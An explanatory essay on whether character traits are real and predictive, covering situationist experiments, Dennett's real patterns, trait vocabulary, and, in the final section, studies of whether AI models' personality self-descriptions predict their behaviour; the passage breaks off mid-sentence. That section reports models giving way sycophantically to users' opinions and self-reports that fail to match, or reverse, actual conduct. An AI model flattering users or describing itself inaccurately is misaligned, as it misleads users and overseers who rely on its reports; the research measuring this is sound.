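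## Do the effects of situations refute character traits?

Narrow questions often predict behaviour better than broad ones. In the late 1990s the American philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman suggested that this may be because most people don't have broad moral traits at all. Their evidence came mainly from experiments in which a small change in circumstances made a large difference to whether people behaved well. Philosophers call their position situationism.

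### The argument

In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) starts from the expectation that virtues are "robust", meaning that they produce the right behaviour even when circumstances make that difficult. If Jim is courageous, we expect him to do his duty on a sinking ship, even if we have never seen him on one. Doris finds this idea of robustness in Aristotle, who thought that good character was firm and hard to change.

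The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out the argument that most people lack robust virtues. If most people had them, well-designed experiments would find most people acting on them, and experiments don't find this. The complaint applies even in versions of the experiments where most people behave well, because their behaviour still depends on things that shouldn't matter to a compassionate person, such as whether they have just found a coin.

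In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris concluded that "people typically lack character". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lack of Character* points out that he thought robust traits were rare, not that nobody had one. He also accepted "local" traits, which appear in only one kind of situation. Metapsychology's *Lack of Character* gives the examples of honesty about returning excess change and honesty on tax returns. Someone might reliably have the first trait but not the second.

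Harman's doubt was broader. In the abstract of his 1999 paper, which is on PhilArchive, he denies that there is any evidence for character traits "in the relevant sense". Local traits did not count, because he required a character trait to be broad. Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*, repeats Harman's example of a person who is afraid only of roller coasters, which hardly makes him a coward. Harman thought that people believe in traits because they overlook the situation and attribute behaviour to character. In *Skepticism about Character Traits*, Harman (2009) no longer thought that social psychology shows there are no traits, only that it should make us less sure that there obviously are.

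### The three experiments

In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin-return slot of a public telephone for some callers but not others. As each caller left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had found a dime helped her, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't.

That is a correlation of about 0.85, roughly twice as large as the effects in the other famous experiments on situations. A result this large from 41 people is suspicious, and other researchers had trouble repeating it. *Feeling Good and Helping* reports two field studies of small unearned rewards that did not support the effect. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists a failed 1976 replication of a related experiment. In that replication, people who found a dime were no more likely than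 others to post a lost letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many other studies have linked good moods to helping. Mood probably does affect helping, but the dime experiment is poor evidence of how large the effect is.

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on careers for seminary graduates, and then walked to another building to record it. On the way he passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Five of the eight students who had time to spare offered some help, as did ten of the 22 who had been told to go straight over and one of the ten who thought they were already late.

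The groups were tiny, and one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, although 10 of the 19 students assigned to talk about the parable helped, compared with 6 of the other 21. The study was too small to show that thinking about the Good Samaritan doesn't make people more helpful, though commentators often repeat this claim. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald challenged it in 1975.

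Darley and Batson also measured three ways of being religious, such as treating religion as a search for meaning. The correlations between these measures and whether a student helped were no stronger than 0.06 in either direction. The correlations with how much help he gave were no stronger than 0.16, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. But none of the three measured compassion, so the results don't rule out that compassionate students were more likely to stop.

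Some of the students said they hadn't realised the man might need help until they thought about it afterwards. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had noticed him and decided to go on. Darley and Batson suggested that they might have failed to stop because they were torn between helping him and helping the experimenter who was waiting for them, rather than because they were callous. Batson and other colleagues found support for this in a 1978 study, in which hurry reduced helping mainly among students who believed that the researcher badly needed them to be on time.

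Milgram told participants to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake. In the version philosophers usually cite, the man was screaming and demanding to be let out by 270 volts. Eighty per cent of participants went at least that far, and 65 per cent went all the way to 450 volts. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped there or one step later.

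Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the whole procedure, but in 2009 Jerry Burger repeated it up to 150 volts, where the man first asks to be released. He found that 70 per cent of participants were ready to continue, compared with about 82 per cent of Milgram's. Gina Perry and her colleagues later went through Milgram's records and found that participants who were convinced the man was in pain were more likely to refuse. So the 65 per cent figure probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger, but the basic finding has held up much better than the dime finding.

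### What an average leaves out

All three experiments observed each person once. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the data for the sake of argument in *Errors about errors* (2002), but he thinks such experiments are a poor test of character. A student who walked past the man in the doorway might have stopped for nine other people that month. Picking up somebody's papers also has little to do with compassion, and plenty of compassionate people wouldn't help.

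Even a perfectly reliable experiment of this kind would leave a gap in the argument. Suppose that four students have these chances of stopping to help someone:

| Student | Not in a hurry | In a hurry, same ranking | In a hurry, ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 20% | 2% |
| Ben | 75% | 12% | 6% |
| Carla | 55% | 6% | 12% |
| Dev | 32% | 2% | 20% |
| Average | 63% | 10% | 10% |

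The numbers for individuals are invented, but their averages match those for the seminarians who had time to spare and those who were late. If hurry leaves the ranking unchanged, Anna is always the most helpful of the four. If hurry reverses it, the people who are most helpful when they have time are the least helpful when they are late. Darley and Batson would have got the same result in either case, because they saw each student in only one condition. A large average effect is therefore compatible with either the presence or the absence of stable differences between people.

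To tell these cases apart, researchers have to observe the same people in several situations, as Hartshorne and May did with schoolchildren. The low correlations they found are better evidence for Doris's view than any of the three famous experiments he cites.

But even a stable ranking would only partly support Doris's opponents, because Anna still walks past four times out of five when she is late. Doris distinguishes between a robust disposition and one that sets people apart. Recoiling from severe pain is robust, but nearly everyone does it, so it doesn't distinguish one person from another. Anna's helpfulness sets her apart from the other three but isn't robust. She is the best of the four to rely on during a busy week, but if you predict that she will stop because she is kind, you will usually be wrong.

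Whether this counts against calling Anna kind depends on how much the word implies about what she will do. Doris thinks a virtue should support confident predictions of particular acts, including difficult ones. Kupperman replies that many trait words imply much less. We call someone a good philosopher despite the occasional bad argument, and a man who is "capable of great cruelty" may not be likely to act cruelly on any given day.

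About a third of Milgram's participants stopped before 450 volts, although they had the same instructions and heard the same screams as the rest. The set-up can't explain why some stopped and others didn't, but a single session can't show that a lasting trait was the reason. An anthropologist told Kupperman that when the experiment was run at Princeton, one student walked out at the start and later exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. But this story is about one person, and people remember it because of what he did later.

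### How people read a situation

Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), argues that situationists wrongly test for dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, in isolation from how people reason. For Aristotle, virtue also involves judging what a situation calls for. Julia Annas has criticised situationists on similar grounds. A student who hurries past the doorway to keep an appointment may look inconsistent to an observer but still be acting on the same values as always. Maria's colleague misread her in this way when he thought she wanted to keep the refund.

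This is a good reason not to score behaviour mechanically, but it makes traits harder to use in predictions. To predict what the student will do next, we must also know how he will see the situation. If his friends excuse him by saying he saw it differently, they need evidence besides the fact that he walked on.

Doris also replies that situations affect perception too. Some of the seminarians who were late apparently failed to see that they had a decision to make. He also doubts that good judgement is enough for virtue if it doesn't affect conduct. He says that "His ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely" would make an uninspiring epitaph.

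According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Sabini and Maury Silver (2005) thought that the experiments have something in common: people in such situations are confused and afraid of embarrassment, and don't realise how strongly this fear affects them. In a 1969 experiment, participants heard a crash in the next room and a woman crying out in pain. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with only 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Milgram's participants would also have had to defy someone who behaved as though nothing was wrong.

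If Sabini and Silver are right, these experiments show that many people share one serious weakness, fear of embarrassment, not that character has little effect on what they do. This fear doesn't explain why a dime should matter, and it only partly explains the effect of hurry. But it does suggest that a prediction based on someone's kindness is most likely to fail when being kind means openly contradicting a person who seems sure of himself.

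Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging for victims. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. A victim could therefore expect help from somebody, but a prediction that a particular bystander would help would usually have been wrong.

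### Narrow traits and mixed traits

Many defenders of Aristotle agree that most people lack the virtues, as Plato and Aristotle themselves thought. This reply protects the theory of virtue, but if the word "honest" applies to almost nobody, it is of little use to an employer, who needs to know what the rest of her staff are like.

Doris argues that people have many local traits, some of them extremely narrow. A woman might reliably pick up a stranger's dropped papers when she has just found a dime, and reliably ignore them when she hasn't. A full list of her local traits would predict her behaviour well in the situations on the list, but it would help with a new situation only if somebody could say which listed one it resembled. Kupperman points to traits of medium breadth, which people have long recognised. For example, a man may be honest about money but not about sex, or brave about injury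 but timid about rejection.

Christian Miller argues that most people have "mixed" traits, which operate in many kinds of situation but are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. Tom, for example, might want to help people in distress and also dread looking foolish. He would then help generously in some cases and walk away in others, and the same two motives would explain what he did in a shop, a station or an office.

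Miller and Doris could agree about everything Tom has done so far and still disagree about what to expect next. Suppose Tom, who has never been on a jury, is called for jury service, and the other jurors start mocking a nervous woman. If he has the mixed trait, he will probably feel sorry for her and say nothing. But we can't predict his reaction from a list of local traits until somebody has seen him in a jury room. The if-then profiles that Shoda, Mischel and Wright found among children at a summer camp are compatible with both views, because stable reactions to five familiar situations could come from one broad trait or from five narrow ones.

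### Forecasting from the situation

Milgram also asked people who had not taken part to predict the results. None of them thought they would go beyond 300 volts themselves, and they expected at most one or two people in a hundred to reach 450. They may well have been right that most participants were decent people, but they were wrong to think that decency would decide the outcome. Someone who knew only the results of earlier sessions could have predicted that every participant would go to 450 volts and been correct about two times in three.

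Doris draws a practical lesson from this. Suppose that your spouse is away and a colleague with whom you have been flirting invites you to dinner. Doris says that if you value fidelity, you should decline by telephone, while that is still easy, rather than go and trust your character to keep you faithful.

Knowing the person still helps with prediction. Suppose that hurry doesn't change how the students rank in helpfulness, and that Anna has a 20 per cent chance of stopping for a stranger when she is late for a lecture. A forecast based only on her record on quiet days would be 90 per cent, which is far too high. The average for people in a hurry is 10 per cent, which is much closer but still too low. The best forecast starts from that average and raises it because Anna is more helpful than the average student.

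## Is a trait a real pattern or only a word?

Knowing that Anna is more helpful than most students helps predict whether she will stop for a stranger, but it is less clear that it explains why she stops. Suppose Dana lies to a client, and a colleague says she did it because she is dishonest. If his only evidence of her dishonesty is this lie, he has only described the lie again. Molière mocked such explanations in a 1673 play in which a medical candidate says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

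If the colleague also knows that Dana lied on her CV and to her landlord, his remark is no longer empty. The client learns from it that this lie was not a one-off and that he should check the next invoice. But he still doesn't learn what makes her lie, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a trait word could ever explain that.

### Four views of trait words

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle compared laws to season tickets because a law entitles us to infer one fact from another. He thought disposition words work in much the same way. If we know that Dana is dishonest and that a lie would save her money, we may infer that she will probably tell one. For Ryle, the word "dishonest" does not name a hidden state that produces her lies, so it does not explain them as a cause would. But something must make the inference reliable, and Ryle doesn't explain what does.

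In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, the psychologists Buss and Craik (1983) treat a trait word as a summary of behaviour. "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period Mary did more arrogant things than is normal. They compare dominance with the brittleness of glass. A glass shatters because of its molecular structure, and someone might take charge after an accident because of genes or social roles. Calling the glass brittle or the person dominant doesn't explain either event. The summary can still help predict behaviour, much as a driver's many past claims lead an insurer to expect more.

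Somebody has to decide which acts to count. Buss and Craik asked students to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people had done that showed their dominance. Judges then rated how good an example each act was. They put forbidding someone to leave the room near the top and walking ahead of everybody else near the bottom. A panel's average rating was fairly reliable, but individual judges often disagreed. Agreement between judges averaged 0.44 for quarrelsome acts and only 0.12 for agreeable ones, where 1 would be perfect. A tally also depends on opportunities. If nobody overpays Maria for a year, she has no honest refunds to count, although Ryle could still say what she would do if somebody did overpay her.

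Gordon Allport, who helped found the study of personality, thought in 1937 that traits were real structures in the nervous system that lead a person to treat many different situations as alike. More recently, Robert McCrae and Paul Costa have described the Big Five as biologically based tendencies. The philosopher David Armstrong held a similar view of dispositions in general, and identified an object's brittleness with the bonding of its molecules. If these realists are right, "Dana lied because she is dishonest" is a rough causal explanation, like "he has a fever because he has an infection" from a doctor who hasn't yet identified the germ. It could also be false, because Dana might have lied to the client out of panic, to the landlord out of spite and on her CV because a friend told her that everyone does.

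Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires is a theory, and probably a false one. He complained that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness, and he expected neuroscience to replace it. The concept of honesty would be discarded with it, because whether a person is honest depends on what they believe. Churchland didn't deny that the theory predicts behaviour well, but a false theory can do that too. Astronomers who thought the stars were fixed to a turning crystal sphere could predict when a star would rise.

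### Dennett's test

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett looked for a position between Churchland's and the strongest forms of realism. He was writing about beliefs, but his test applies just as well to traits. He printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program made five black bars in each rectangle by filling every row with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, but it also changed some dots at random.

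Listing all 900 dots of such a picture takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If few dots are wrong, the message "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…" is shorter. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions was so long that this method saved nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He did not count calling a picture "F" as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

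A pattern can therefore be real even though it has exceptions. Dennett also used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one exceptionless rule about their neighbours. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. An observer can predict where a glider will go without working out the state of each cell, but only "provided nothing encroaches". So even when everybody knows the strict law, the most useful generalisations still have exceptions.

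For a trait, the raw record might be a list of 1,000 occasions on which Maria could either tell the truth or lie to her own advantage. Writing 1 for the truth and 0 for a lie takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose she tells the truth 90 per cent of the time, and that each choice is independent of the others. An efficient code uses short symbols for common outcomes and long ones for rare outcomes. The ideal length for an outcome of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, which is about 0.152 for a truth and 3.322 for a lie. (Codes achieve fractions of a bit by packing many choices together.) The average per choice is then:

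0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits

The whole record takes about 469 bits, a saving of 531. By Dennett's test there is certainly a pattern in what Maria does. But "honest" doesn't deserve credit for all of it. If everyone tells the truth 90 per cent of the time, a person who has never heard of Maria can use the same code, and calling her honest saves nothing. If the average person tells the truth 70 per cent of the time, a code designed for the average person needs about 637 bits for Maria's record:

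| What the code assumes | Bits for Maria's 1,000 choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| She is like the average person (70% truthful) | 637 |
| She is 90% truthful | 469 |

So what we know about people in general saves 363 bits, and what we know about Maria saves another 168.

The label also adds to the length of the description. Suppose half the staff tell the truth 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent. Saying which half someone belongs to takes one bit. Compared with treating everyone as average, it saves about 0.147 bits per choice, so after seven choices it has saved more than the one bit it added. Someone who kept a running tally of each person's choices would soon discover the right rate and do almost as well without labels. The word is therefore most useful to people who haven't been watching, such as Maria's next employer.

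The real length of a trait description also depends on how people apply the word. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having that pattern, and requires that a short computer program could do the interpreting. If Maria's colleagues needed forty pages of rulings on which remarks count as lies, "honest" would be a much longer description than it looks.

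### Does a useful pattern have to be a cause?

A short description can help an observer predict events without naming their cause, as a barometer reading does with a storm. Dennett replies in a footnote that anyone who finds the kind of predictive pattern he has in mind has discovered a causal power, because the pattern makes a difference that experimenters can test by changing the conditions. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's colour will matter less than what passers-by take it to mean.

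That is convincing about the sign only because a restaurant owner could change the wording and count the customers. Judged by compression alone, the barometer would have done equally well. Similarly, the 168 bits show that Maria's record differs from the average person's, but not that honesty produced the difference.

An orderly record also doesn't require an orderly process behind it. Dennett produced nearly the same black bars in another way. He scattered black dots most thickly around five centres, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. This gradually sharpened the edges, although no step contained the rule "ten black, ten white". Allport might therefore be wrong that the nervous system contains a structure for honesty, even if the word "honest" shortens the record of what people do.

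Two descriptions can also fit the same person. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both make money betting on what she will do, and when one wrongly predicts that she will order the steak, he treats the failure as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right, which is plausible if their successes and failures balance out indefinitely. But "Maria is honest" and "Maria is afraid of the auditors" lead to different predictions about what she will do with errors that no audit could find, and after fifty such errors one description would probably save far fewer bits than the other.

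Dennett contrasts everyday psychology with astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. He says people have got rich from astrology's patterns "only by selling the patterns to others", never by betting on them.

### Is the pattern in people or in their vocabulary?

Dennett could count the dots in his example, but most records of human traits are people's answers to questions about themselves or others. According to the lexical hypothesis, people coin and keep words for the personal differences that matter most to them, so a dictionary is a rough inventory of traits. In 1936 Allport and Henry Odbert collected nearly 18,000 such words from an English dictionary. Later researchers asked people to rate themselves or others on much shorter lists, and looked for adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. The Big Five came largely from this work.

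Ratings of "talkative" and "outgoing" might go together because people who talk a lot also go out a lot. Or they might go together because the words mean nearly the same thing. The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued for the second explanation, which they called the systematic distortion hypothesis. As Romer and Revelle (1984) recount in *Personality Traits*, Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies in which three sets of figures were available for the same categories of behaviour:

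- how strongly the behaviours correlated when observers recorded them on the spot;
- how strongly they correlated when the observers later rated the same people from memory;
- how similar in meaning people judged the categories to be.

The correlations in the memory ratings closely followed similarity of meaning (0.75 on average). The correlations in the behaviour recorded on the spot followed it much less closely (0.26), and they matched the correlations in the memory ratings just as weakly (about 0.25).

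In the records of 30 boys at Theodore Newcomb's summer camp, loudly expressing delight or disapproval was almost uncorrelated with talking a lot at the table (0.08). When observers rated the boys afterwards, the correlation between the two was 0.92. The raters also agreed with one another almost as well about behaviour that one or none of them had seen, such as whether a boy made his bed, as about behaviour that many had seen (0.64 against 0.71). Newcomb reasoned that if raters could agree this well when guessing, their agreement was poor evidence that their other ratings were accurate.

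Shweder and D'Andrade denied that differences between people cluster in the way trait words suggest, though they didn't deny that people differ in stable ways. On their view, an observer who can't remember whether a loud boy talked at meals fills the gap with what the words imply.

Jack Block and two colleagues objected in 1979 that counting acts is a crude way to measure complicated psychological concepts, and that the way researchers define behaviours affects how strongly they correlate. Romer and Revelle identified a more specific fault, which was that observers recording acts on the spot usually ticked only the category that best fitted each one. If a mother tells her son "Well done, keep going", an observer who ticks "praises" doesn't tick "encourages", so the two categories look unrelated or even opposed. Yet the same observer later rates the mother high on both scales.

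To test this, Romer and Revelle had eight psychology students read 32 sentences about eight imaginary people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four of the students chose the best of eight trait words for each sentence. The other four rated each sentence on all eight. Everyone then rated the eight people from memory. The average correlations between the three sets of figures were:

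| | One word per sentence | Ratings on all eight words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and immediate records | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Meaning and memory ratings | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate records and memory ratings | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The first group's results look like Shweder and D'Andrade's, but the second group's show no sign that memory added distortion. So the tick-one method could have produced much of the original finding.

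But the students only read sentences that already contained trait adjectives, about people whom the experimenters had made consistent. They never saw how anyone behaved. One student in the second group remembered almost nothing about which person had which traits, since her immediate and later ratings of the eight people correlated at only 0.11. Yet the correlations between traits in her two sets of ratings matched at 0.92. Evidently, someone's ratings can show a very tidy structure of traits even when they are wrong about the individuals.

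Romer and Revelle reply that there is nothing wrong with using words consistently. If people differ in friendliness, friendly people will tend to be less hostile, because that is partly what "friendly" means. This is a fair defence of the raters. But we then learn little about people from a correlation between "friendly" and "not hostile", because the meanings of the words already lead us to expect it.

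Similar meaning is only one possible reason why ratings on different trait words correlate. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) lists four others. Two characteristics may have a common cause, such as a childhood experience, or one may affect the other. The rater may like the person, and therefore call him joyful and deny that he is jealous. Or the rater may tend to agree with whatever the item says. In most studies that correlate ratings, researchers can't tell these reasons apart, and several may operate at once.

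### Predicting answers from the wording

Language models have made it much easier to find out how far wording alone can account for answers to questionnaires. *What are we really measuring?* reports that more than a decade ago, researchers reproduced patterns of answers in surveys about organisations using simple programs that tracked which words occur together. Hommel and Arslan adapted a language model, SurveyBot3000, to predict correlations between survey items, and *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* reports that it can do so accurately.

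The Big Five can emerge without a questionnaire. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* analyses the probabilities that language models assigned to trait adjectives as the next word. Five dimensions resembling the Big Five accounted for 74.3 per cent of the variation.

In August 2026 Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy published a more unusual test, *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*, in the journal *iScience*. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write one personality questionnaire based on the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and another based on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 also estimated the average answer to each item and the correlations between items before anyone answered. Then 600 people filled in both questionnaires and a standard Big Five test.

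TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that GPT-4's estimates of people's average answers correlated with the actual averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrological one. For the relationships between items, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.69, respectively. GPT-4 predicted people's answers to statements from a theory with no scientific support about as well as their answers to statements from a diagnostic manual. Accurate predictions of this kind are therefore no evidence that the theory behind a questionnaire is true.

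The participants' answers didn't follow the astrological groupings. For example, traits that the textbook assigned to the fire signs didn't go together. Instead, the items formed broader groups that resembled established personality dimensions. So people weren't simply agreeing to whatever bundle of traits a text proposed. The finding doesn't rule out a subtler influence of language, because traits that an astrologer gives to Leos, such as "brave" and "generous", may not be close in meaning.

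The astrology items also predicted things about people's lives. Therapy Toronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses* says both new questionnaires predicted depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as the Big Five test did, but TechRadar says the astrological one did worse on mental health. Either way, a statement like "I worry a lot" can be informative about someone even if it was inspired by a book on astrology.

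These results describe groups, though they are easy to mistake for predictions about individuals. An average answer is a base rate, so knowing it doesn't provide the saving that "honest" was supposed to provide in Maria's case. A correlation between two items means that people who agree with one tend to agree with the other, but it doesn't show who those people are. Monsa and her colleagues caution that predicting average responses does not establish that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

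In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Big Five answers of 816 individual people and asked the models to answer nine other questionnaires as each person would. The correlations between questionnaires in the models' answers closely matched those in the human answers, with more than 88 per cent of the variation in common. But the study only used some of a person's questionnaire answers to predict others, and did not test predictions of what the person did.

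The models also draw on more than wording, because they learned from text by people who had spent their lives watching other people. That text probably included a good deal of published psychology. If anxious people sleep badly, writers will often mention the two together, and a model will pick this up. *SEMbeddings* describes similarities between words as partly reflecting the behaviour and feelings behind them, but adds that language models cannot directly detect influences such as genes or social circumstances. A correct prediction from text therefore fits both the lexical hypothesis and Shweder and D'Andrade's.

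In *Encoding of pretrained large language models mirrors the genetic architectures*, Xu, Obradovich and colleagues (2025) found that language models could account for up to 51 per cent of the genetic correlation between items on a neuroticism questionnaire, but this figure doesn't tell us whether neuroticism is a single thing. Two items are genetically correlated if the genetic variants associated with agreeing with one are also associated with agreeing with the other. Such a correlation suggests that the answers reflect something about the people who gave them. But if two items are near-paraphrases, mostly the same people will agree with both, and the genetic results will match for that reason.

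To tell whether consistency comes from people or from the words used to describe them, researchers need outcomes that don't depend on anyone choosing a trait word, such as Hartshorne and May's altered exam papers or Mischel and Peake's measures of punctual work. Correlations among these outcomes are about 0.1 to 0.2, far below the 0.92 in the ratings of Newcomb's campers, so trait words probably make people seem more consistent than they are. But the correlations are above zero, and similar wording can't explain why a child who copies answers on one test is slightly more likely than others to peek during a puzzle.

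## Do AI models' self-descriptions predict what they do?

A language model can fill in a personality questionnaire about itself. If its answers predicted its behaviour, a hospital could use the questionnaire to check whether an AI assistant was cautious before letting it advise patients. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge reported that personality tests could give meaningful results for some models. Later studies have mostly found that a model's answers predict its behaviour poorly.

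### The 2023 claim

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave Google's PaLM models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. To vary the answers, they put a short description of a person before each item, such as someone who liked mushroom ravioli and whose mother worked at a bank, and told the model to answer accordingly.

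Psychologists call a test reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The larger models with extra training in following instructions answered items about the same trait consistently, and their scores on the two questionnaires largely agreed. For the largest model, scores on matching traits correlated at 0.90 on average. Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that the tests were reliable and valid for these models.

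They also had the largest model write 225,000 social media posts while adopting personalities that ranged from extremely low to extremely high on each trait. Software then estimated personality from the posts. These estimates correlated with the model's questionnaire scores at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same instructions about personality preceded both the questionnaire and the posts. A model told to be extremely anxious will agree that it worries a lot and will also write anxious posts. The correlation shows that the model followed its instructions both times, not that a model without such instructions has a personality that its answers reveal. In 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the work, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Cambridge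 Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* called it the first "scientifically validated" framework of its kind and said that it covered 18 models.

### Steady answers and unrelated behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' answers with their choices. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-control. The models then did four tasks that psychologists had designed for people:

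- To measure risk-taking, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them.
- To measure social bias, it matched words to groups, for example pleasant and unpleasant words to names typical of Black and white people.
- To measure honesty, it answered factual questions, said how confident it was, and later rated its confidence again. One score compared its confidence with its accuracy, and another compared the two ratings.
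- To measure sycophancy, it gave its view on a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Han and colleagues recorded whether it switched.

The honesty task tests only part of what people mean by "honesty", because a model could judge its own accuracy perfectly and still deceive someone.

Han and colleagues compared six models with their versions from before post-training and found that the post-trained models' Big Five answers varied about 40 per cent less. But the steadier answers did not predict behaviour. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Alibaba's largest Qwen model was the only one that clearly beat chance, with 82 per cent of its links in that direction.

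A model might have stable traits that affect its behaviour differently from how they affect people's, and this comparison would miss them. But Han and colleagues also tried changing the traits. When they told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as far more agreeable but gave way to users' opinions about as often as before. Instructions to show self-control likewise changed the self-descriptions but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. Perhaps an instruction about personality affects the style of a social media post more easily than it affects a choice between options.

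### Asking about a particular act

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, so Big Five questionnaires may have been the wrong tool. Several members of the same team tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They based their questions on the theory of planned behaviour, which focuses on a person's attitudes and intentions towards one specific act. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. For example, the researchers asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

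Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on versions of the same four tasks. In one arrangement, the questionnaire and the task were part of a single conversation. In the other, the task came in a fresh conversation that contained no record of the model's answers. Within each arrangement, they varied the standing instructions, the randomness of the replies and the policy that the questionnaire asked about, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. A positive correlation means that a model tended to act in line with its answers across these variations:

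| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | within 0.07 of zero |

The Big Five results were no better in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, answers to specific questions predicted honesty and sycophancy at least as well as intentions predict behaviour in people. When the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation fell only slightly for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy.

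Kocielnik and colleagues propose two explanations for such correlations. One is priming. A language model continues whatever text is in front of it, so a page of questions about avoiding losses may make it play cautiously. The other is a common cause, something in the model that shapes both its answers and its actions. Starting a fresh conversation removes the earlier answers, so priming by them cannot explain a correlation that survives.

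For sycophancy, priming is the better explanation. The models described themselves fairly similarly in shared and fresh conversations (a correlation of 0.59), but how readily they gave way in one was unrelated to how readily they gave way in the other (−0.02). For the largest Qwen model, the correlation was −0.96, so the settings in which it gave way most in a shared conversation tended to be those in which it gave way least in a fresh one.

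The honesty correlation mostly remained across separate conversations, which suggests a common cause, though Kocielnik and colleagues regard this as provisional. That cause may not be a lasting tendency of the model. The conversations had the same standing instructions and randomness setting, so a phrase in those instructions could have affected both the model's answers and its behaviour on the task.

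The social bias result survived too, but it was reversed, so the more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire. A forecaster who knew about the reversal could make good predictions from the models' self-descriptions, but one who took them at face value would do worse than one who ignored them.

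The models varied widely around these averages. Only two of the 11, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had clearly positive correlations across separate conversations, both at about 0.65. The largest Qwen model's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent, but did not produce a clear positive correlation in any of the other nine. The results across separate conversations matter to the hospital because it would ask its questions once and then use the assistant in thousands of new conversations.

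### Answers that ignore the question

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) asked whether the questionnaire scores measure traits at all. A respondent who tends to choose high numbers, whatever the item says, has a response bias. Psychologists detect this by including both forward-worded items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and reverse-worded ones, such as "I keep my cool".

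Meyer and colleagues assume that each answer *x* is made up as follows:

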